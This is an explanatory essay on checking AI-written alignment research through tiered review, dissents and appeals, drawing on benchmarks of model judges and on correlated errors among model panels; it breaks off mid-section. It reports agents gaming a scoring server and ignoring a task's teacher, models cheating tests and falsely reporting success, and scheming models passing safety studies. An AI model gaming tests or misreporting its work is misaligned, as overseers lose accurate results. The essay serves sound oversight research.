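# Layered review and recorded dissent for AI-assisted alignment research

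## What AI-assisted conceptual research is and why it is hard to review

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. AI systems now do part of this research, including proposing training methods, running experiments and writing arguments for conclusions about other AI systems. Conceptual research is research whose conclusions rest mainly on argument, because no experiment or proof settles them. Examples include an account of how a future model might deceive its developers and a judgement that a set of test results justifies releasing a model.

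Layered review is a procedure for checking conceptual work written by AI systems. It borrows four devices from courts: successive tiers of reviewers, written dissents, appeals, and the power to overturn earlier decisions. Each review covers one memo, an AI-written document that argues for a single stated conclusion.

### Research with and without a score

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number go up" research, where reviewers only check whether some metric improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", reviewers ask vaguer questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, experiments and mathematics don't help much, so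 reviewers have to think and argue. His standard examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting.

Carlsmith's definition depends on the tools available for checking a result, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test it. A question can also leave the category, as some early ideas about deceptive models did when models became capable enough to test them on. Whether a question belongs in the category depends on whether the test exists when somebody has to decide.

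Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record in conceptual fields, because experts there keep disagreeing far longer than experts in the empirical sciences do. Alignment research ranges from conceptual work to work whose results can be scored, and the best-known successes of automation come from work that can be scored.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Two studies from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how far this has gone. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples for a larger and more capable one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

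PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's performance, *s* is the strong student's performance after training with the teacher's help, and *c* is the same student's performance with correct labels. A score of 0 means the student does no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, over 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000.

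The best method also worked, though unevenly, on data that the agents had not used in their search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method made results on code worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and found no statistically significant gain, but they tested only that one idea and used a simple scoring method.

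The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher altogether. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to try to mitigate ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours repeatedly training a small open model. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained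 model and a perfect result. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

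### Why a memo is different

Both teams limit their claims. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as "unusually well-suited to automation" because a single objective number measures success, and adds that most alignment problems are less neat. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because fixes could be tested against benchmarks set in advance instead of relying on open-ended human judgement.

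The agents used that number to decide which of their many attempts to build on, and the researchers used it to find where a method stopped working, as with code and with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers could also identify a weakness in the scoring because they had measured it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the August study, reports that the models' ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods. The researchers' safeguard missed these drops because it could detect only a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points or more.

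Suppose an AI system drafts 150 memos on whether a model is safe, and a judge picks the best. Selection helps if the judge's ratings track correctness. If they track persuasiveness instead, the judge picks the most persuasive memo, and there is no hidden benchmark to reveal the difference. Generating many attempts and selecting the best worked well in the two studies, but it can do harm when the judge is poor. How good model judges are has to be measured.

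Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in every domain, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate vaguer tasks. The methods found in that study transferred unevenly to code and produced no gain on Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that they were not yet general enough.

### The argument that errors will go undetected

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) makes the fullest case for worry. It argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that the research agents are not scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

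Their argument starts from a common plan in which each generation of agents helps assess the next. The end product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often such claims turn out true. If it is good enough, developers deploy the new model, which helps assess its successor, so a mistake in one round can damage the next.

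An assessment of this kind depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task lacks the clear criteria for success that a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has. It may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The two such tasks that matter most here are deciding what a test result implies about a model's alignment and combining many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties overlap. The first is hard because nobody can safely put the model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does.

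Agents that learn conceptual research from human feedback will also learn the flaws in that feedback, and reviewers with the same blind spots will pass the results. In physics, experiments can correct such shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then special relativity forced them to give it up. Alignment has no equally safe corrective, because an over-optimistic assessment may not be exposed until a model already in use misbehaves.

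People make these errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to spot:

- Training rewards work that human judges approve. The errors that survive are concentrated among those the judges miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is in a test. A reviewer used to human colleagues may not think to look.
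- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents produce a great deal of research. An assessment may rest on a very large body of it, with links between the pieces that nobody has traced.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

These arguments rest mostly on mechanism, with less evidence behind them than the list suggests. The paper cites developers' reports that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models make false claims under pressure, but not that careful reviewers miss them, since the testers knew the right answer. The paper says only that reviewed AI research might contain more errors than reviewed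 human research.

The paper's most important distinction for designing a review procedure is between output-level and aggregation-level failures. An output-level failure is a false conclusion in an individual study, while an aggregation-level failure is a mistake in combining studies that are each correct within their stated uncertainty.

### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the second failure with ten papers, and a version of their case will serve as a running example. An AI system writes a memo about a successor model that its developer wants to release. The system cites ten studies, each of which found some evidence that the model is not scheming, and concludes that the model is very probably safe. Each study is competent, but all ten rely on the unstated assumption that training has given the model one stable character, which governs its behaviour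 in both tests and ordinary use.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. If the assumption holds, each study always gives a reassuring result for an honest model and does so half the time for a scheming one. Ten independent reassuring results then divide the odds of scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which lowers the probability to about 0.02%.

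If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and a scheming model would pass all ten studies in that case, the probability that a scheming model produces ten reassuring results is 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, instead of 0.001. The probability of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before. Running a hundred studies of the same sort would only lower it to 2.4%, so testing the assumption would help more.

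A reviewer who checks the ten studies one at a time will find nothing wrong, because no single study contains the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues point out that having an agent pick out a few key studies does not solve the problem either, since the review then depends entirely on the agent's choice. They are also doubtful about existing forms of scalable oversight, the methods by which weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. Most of these methods, including debate between two AI systems, split a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see no satisfactory way yet to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked.

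### A more hopeful view of evaluation

Carlsmith shares much of this concern but expects more from experiment. He argues that developers should first automate empirical alignment research, which humans have a good track record of evaluating, and then use a great deal of this automated research to improve how the rest is evaluated. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in a specialised field from a model's training data and see whether non-specialists with AI help can arrive at them. They could also study how models generalise from tasks that people can check to harder ones that people can still check, and use the pattern to predict how models will behave on tasks that people cannot check.

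He also requires only that the evaluation be good enough to draw out work at the level of the best human experts, which is easier than certifying the truth of every conclusion or supervising a superintelligence. He distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. People who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers have to rely more on the text itself, unless tests of the system's behaviour or tools for reading its internal workings can provide similar evidence.

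The two positions differ on generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. Carlsmith thinks that enough experiments on nearby tasks could justify a fair degree of trust. They are closer on the running example. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. The ten-study memo goes wrong at that step. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he again accepted that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research.

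LessWrong readers of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* pressed him on unstated assumptions. One described two repeatable measurements of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. This reader thought one of them rested on a false assumption that the researchers never noticed they were making. Carlsmith replied that experiments can test this explanation once somebody proposes it. The reader answered that nobody may ever propose it. A person can usually check an omission that an AI system points out, but nobody can verify its report that nothing is missing.

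An objection to a memo gives people something definite to examine, while an approval gives them very little, even when several reviewers agree. This is a reason to keep a record of objections, including those that are outvoted.

### Four devices from courts

Courts, too, must settle questions that no experiment can decide, and they have routines for dealing with the possibility that a judge was wrong.

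In the review of memos, a tier is one stage with its own reviewers, question and powers, and a panel is the group of reviewers who judge the same memo at that stage. Reviewers in one tier might check the ten studies separately, and those in a higher tier might ask what all ten depend on. Federal courts in the United States also have tiers with different jobs. A case usually begins in a district court, may go on to a court of appeals, and in a few instances reaches the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, tells litigants that they cannot present new evidence to it; its judges review the existing record for mistakes of law or fact. A panel of three judges normally hears an appeal, and according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the judges play no part in deciding who hears which case.

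A dissent is a written opinion by a judge who disagrees with the majority's decision. It doesn't change the outcome, but it preserves the reasons for the disagreement so that later judges and lawyers can find and use them. For a memo, a dissent is a reviewer's recorded disagreement with the panel's decision, with reasons. If two members of a panel accept the ten-study memo and the third writes that every study presupposes a stable character, the memo still passes, but the people who rely on it can see which assumption to worry about.

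According to U.S. Courts, a party who appeals must try to persuade the higher court's judges in a written brief that the trial court made an error. The system works partly because the losing side has a strong motive to look for mistakes. A memo that passes review has no losing side, and the people who wanted its conclusion will be content. An appeal against a memo therefore starts either with a request from someone who sees a problem or with an automatic rule, such as one that sends any memo with a dissent on a release decision to the next tier.

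Courts can also replace earlier decisions. A higher court may reverse a judgment in the same case, or a court may overrule a precedent when it concludes in a later case that the precedent was wrong. For memos, "reversal" means that either a higher tier or a later panel has replaced an earlier decision. Suppose that a year after the release, new experiments show that models of this type behave differently once they recognise a test. A later panel can then withdraw the approval of the ten-study memo. By then, the model may already be helping to assess its successor, and other memos may have cited the first one as settled.

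## Testing whether models and people can judge conceptual work

A review panel is useful only if its members can tell a sound memo from an unsound one, so each reviewer, model or human, should pass a test before getting a vote. Conceptual work has no answer key, so most tests compare a reviewer's judgements with those of experienced people. Two sets of results from August 2026 give very different impressions of how well models do.

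### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The proposals describe experiments and are not memos, but as with memos, nobody can look up which one is better.

The team started from 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

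Working alone, the researchers hardly agreed. Their preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Baig and colleagues found that agreement over all judgements slipped to 49% after discussion, but agreement on judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. The discussions may have helped mainly by teaching researchers when to be confident, although the 68% rests on only about 60 comparisons.

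For the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs, with that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate human accuracy, the team compared these answers with scores from researchers in the other discussion pair, and they matched 77% of the time. In a more direct comparison, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they matched 83% of the time.

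The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the other 18 scored between 41% and 59%. Guessing on 92 pairs will usually produce a score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%, so the top score is weak evidence of ability. Fable 5's improvement from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort is somewhat better evidence. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

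On the remaining 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31%. Researchers and models both had instructions not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question, but the models often did. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

Newer models did not do reliably better. The three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. With only 92 pairs, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

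### Rating single arguments

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into one score. The largest, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), makes up 60% of the index. A model reads a position and an argument against it, then rates the argument. The dataset contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because expert ratings are noisy, even a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85.

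ACCoRD, which makes up 20% of the index, tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should never rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The index uses 567 of these checks, all verified by people. DTBench makes up the last 20%. Its 407 multiple-choice questions test reasoning about decisions in unusual situations, such as when someone can predict the model's choice or the model faces a copy of itself. Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

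The estimated ceiling for the whole index is 91 (0.6 × 85 for LMCA, plus 0.2 × 100 each for ACCoRD and DTBench). On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Even with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench, it would have needed at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6, so its ratings follow the experts' fairly closely. It scored 51% on TASTE.

LMCA depends on the idea that people can judge an argument more easily than a conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. Philosophers cannot settle whether utilitarianism is true, but they can agree that it has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare, and that this objection is nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian has limited the claim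 to finite cases.

One item in the dataset shows how definite these judgements can be. It presents an argument for the position that moral conclusions can follow from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything she believes is true. It follows that Bertie has that duty.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, since the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. People can recognize those scores as a mistake even if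 they disagree about whether facts can ever imply obligations.

The case for this approach is mostly informal. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few large debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important. They admit the approach is hard to justify in theory. Someone still has to combine the arguments into a conclusion, as with the ten-study memo.

### Training a better judge

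Expert ratings can also improve a model's judgement. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to predict LMCA ratings. They measured how often it ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting an error more heavily when the experts had rated the two critiques further apart. Training on a few hundred critiques closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

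Most of the gain came from spotting bad critiques. On one set of test items, the original model gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It made the same error with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it never made this error with either kind. The original model may have given high scores to fluent writing with poor reasoning, although the dataset's creators had also selected some critiques that earlier model judges overrated.

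The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, but in a follow-up test on one split of the data, longer training improved the judge's performance in both languages. A developer could therefore train a judge cheaply. Using that judge to train other models is riskier, because they may learn to write arguments that exploit its weaknesses.

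### Why models do better on arguments than on proposals

An argument in LMCA has a fixed target, and most of what a rater needs is in the text. The value of a research proposal also depends on how the experiments will turn out, what other people have already done and how much the answer matters. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements from the researchers' recorded discussions. Different expectations about how a technique or a future model would behave caused 23%, different weightings of importance, novelty and practicality caused 21%, and misreading caused 17%.

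Models have trouble with this weighing. Baig and colleagues asked them separately which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's judgments of novelty had a correlation of 0.36 with the researchers' preferences but only 0.12 with its own preferences, so it could recognise a quality the researchers valued but gave it little weight when choosing. Its preferences mostly followed its judgments of importance, with a correlation of 0.75, but those judgments were a worse guide to the researchers' preferences, with a correlation of 0.23.

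LMCA is also an easier test than TASTE in some ways. Cooper and colleagues warn that its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model can score well partly by recognising style. In TASTE, one model wrote all the proposals, so style is less of a clue to quality. Automated graders had also already removed many of the weaker proposals, so the differences in quality are probably smaller.

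Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and the results are scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on fixed machine learning problems by having them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach the same score, although the estimate is imprecise. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

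These results favour giving models narrow tasks in review. A model that does well on LMCA could help rate the objection that all ten studies in the running example assume a stable character. The model's opinion on whether the memo's overall risk estimate is right should count for much less until it has passed a test of that task.

### Whether agreement with experts means being right

A model that disagrees with the experts could be correct. TASTE is especially open to this objection, because each answer comes from one researcher and a single person supplied 38 of the 92. A rough calculation shows how much difference random mistakes could make. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability:

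q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 77% of the time, *q* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match TASTE's answers 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. Random mistakes in TASTE's answers therefore explain little of the models' poor performance.

Mistakes that all the experts share are a more serious problem. If they hold the same false belief, a model loses marks for being right, and measuring agreement won't reveal the error. Tests whose answers don't depend on expert opinion help a little. For example, a model that rates "A and B" as more probable than A is wrong whatever the experts think. But a consistent set of beliefs can still be false. Old disputes that experiments later settled would make a better test, provided the model had not already learned the outcome in training. Some early ideas about deceptive models could supply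 examples.

Another objection is that nobody had enough time. The TASTE researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is about ten minutes per proposal in total. LMCA's raters spent 5 to 15 minutes on a single short argument, and they also spent seven to eight hours discussing their ratings for a validation set of about 50 arguments. More time might well improve human agreement on proposals. Extra reasoning might help some models too, but in TASTE only Fable 5 improved with it both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

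The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers could discuss the proposals with a partner and the models could not. The 77% is for people who had discussed the proposals and were tested on pairs where one had seemed clearly better to somebody. A lone researcher with ten minutes would probably do worse. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers chose model-written proposals over human-written ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result could easily be noise, and human reviewers need to pass a test as well.

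### Leniency and the wording of the question

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can spot badly designed research before anyone carries it out. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and removed the results. Conference reviewers had given 458 of the papers low marks for soundness and 641 high marks. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis.

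With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval fell to 20% for unsound proposals, but it also fell to 36% for sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

Suppose 20 of 100 memos are flawed and models judge memos as they judged these proposals. With the ordinary prompt, they approve 88 memos, of which 15 are flawed, so approval lowers the chance that a memo is flawed only from 20% to 17%. With the strict prompt, approval lowers it to 12%, but the models reject 51 of the 80 sound memos. A rejection under the ordinary prompt is more informative than an approval, since 44% of the rejected memos are flawed.

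The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including results the models could not see. To check whether this mattered, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same information as the models. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. GPT-5.4 did notice gross errors. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis. A test that uses only obvious flaws would therefore make a reviewer look much better than it is.

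Model judges can be lenient with legal work too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish researchers had models take the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. None passed the written part, but other models acting as examiners often marked the answers more generously than the official examiners did.

The order of the options also affects judgements. In TASTE, swapping the two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preference by 4 to 25 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some of that change also appeared when the team asked the same question twice.

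### When the human raters disagree

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one "correct" answer, which can make a model judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three software benchmarks. In one, six people used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate short notes explaining code changes, and their ratings differed by at least two points on nearly half of the notes.

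The usual method compares the model with the median of the human ratings, but compares the humans with one another. The median is less noisy than any one person's rating, so the model has an easier target. He et al. instead held out each person in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. By this measure, the best model judge from each of the three original studies did worse than people overall.

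Some models still seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, but for code summaries this did not show that the model was a better judge. He and colleagues found the same apparent advantage when they put a held-out human in the model's place. The advantage came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed.

TASTE uses held-out researchers but leaves out pairs that nobody felt strongly about, so it gives little information about how reviewers handle close calls. In LMCA, more than half of the arguments have only one expert rating. A test for memo reviewers should keep every individual rating and report results on disputed items separately.

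### A qualification procedure

The following procedure uses these findings, but its thresholds are judgement calls that nobody has tested.

1. Fix the reviewer's settings. For a model, these include the version, the prompt and the amount of reasoning. A change to any of them creates a new reviewer, which has to qualify again.
2. Assemble 100 sound and 100 flawed memos and keep them private. Use old disputes that evidence has since settled, memos on which experts agreed with strong confidence after discussion, and memos with planted errors, including subtle ones.
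3. Require the reviewer to approve at least 70% of the sound memos and reject at least 70% of the flawed ones. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time on both kinds will almost always pass, and one who guesses almost never will. None of the twelve models in SoundnessBench met this standard on the full set with either prompt, although GPT-5.4 came close with the ordinary one.
4. Have the reviewer rate objections to the memos, including disputed ones. The correlation with the experts' ratings should be within 0.1 of what a held-out expert achieves on the same objections.
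5. Repeat part of the test with the question reworded and any options in a different order. The verdict should change on no more than 10% of memos.
6. Retest models every three months, replacing a third of the memos each time in case some have leaked. Retest people once a year.

At ten minutes per memo, the full set would take a person more than 30 hours. People could judge 30 memos of each kind instead, but a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would then fail about one time in eight. Anyone who narrowly fails should therefore get a second attempt with new memos.

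A reviewer who fails the test can still submit objections for others to check, but does not get a vote. Passing shows only that a reviewer is good enough individually, and several reviewers who pass may still make the same mistakes.

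## Setting up the review tiers

Adding reviewers to a panel helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Language models share many of their mistakes, so a large panel of models is worth only a few independent reviewers. The money is probably better spent on a second stage that works differently than on more models.

### Nine judges worth two votes

The case for large panels goes back to a jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely than not to be right and they vote independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows.

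In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (May 2026) tested how far this holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, each model read a pair of short texts and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, each model picked the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

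On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two datasets, the panel did worse than the best single model, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items of the main dataset, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent voters, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

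A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of votes. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose these scores have the same variance σ² for every judge and the same correlation φ for every pair of judges. Adding up the scores of *k* judges gives *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of φσ². Dividing the total by *k*² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

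σ² (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This *n* is the effective number of votes. It equals *k* if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. As the panel grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. Kohli measured an average φ of 0.391 on the main dataset. The table compares that value with two lower ones.

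| Reviewers | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Upper limit | 2.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, going from three reviewers to nine adds half an independent vote. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than nine at 0.391.

The formula assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation, although the real correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16 votes instead of 2.18. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's error rate from the pattern of votes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. Asking the models to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy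 to 69.2%.

### From short texts to memos

Kohli's tasks resemble conceptual work in that people judge the answers and often disagree, but they differ in most other respects. The texts are short, there are two or three permitted answers, and in the main runs the models replied with a single word. Reviewing a memo means following a long argument and noticing what it leaves out. The correlation for memo review could be higher or lower than 0.391, and Kohli warns that it may differ for open-ended work.

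Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings. All nine models were wrong on 51 items of the main dataset, and 36 of these were in the third of items that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also simulated independent judges who found the same items difficult, and at least two-thirds of the gap remained on every dataset.

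A vote also discards the reviewers' reasons. One good objection can be worth more than the formula suggests, if someone raises it and the panel does more than count votes.

A developer can measure φ for its own reviewers using the qualification test proposed above. The test has 200 memos, and Kohli's estimate became stable after 200 to 300 items. The developer should calculate the correlation separately for the flawed memos, because approving a flawed memo is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one.

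### Shared errors across models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

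Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on items from the three sources Kohli used. The larger panels were still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. The count depends on what a panel is for. Measured by how well they reproduced the whole spread of human answers, the panels were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

Choosing panel members as a group, rather than by individual accuracy, helped a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the strong models they removed were redundant.

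Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests juries made of repeated answers from a single model. On one benchmark, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, three answers are equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one answer, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

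For review, the worst case is that two reviewers both approve something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability as:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the two reviewers approve false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Two reviewers who barely pass the qualification test each approve 30% of flawed memos. If their errors are independent, both approve 9% of the flawed memos. With a correlation of 0.39, both approve 17%. If the second reviewer is the same model asked again, with a correlation of 0.95, both approve 29%, so the second review catches almost none of the flawed memos that the first approved.

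The formula also shows why buying models from different companies is a weak remedy. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual error rates matter as well as correlation, so choosing a less accurate reviewer from a different family may be no improvement.

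### Why some panels beat a large judge

An earlier result seems to contradict all this. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models from different companies with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel agreed with people more closely and cost less than a seventh as much.

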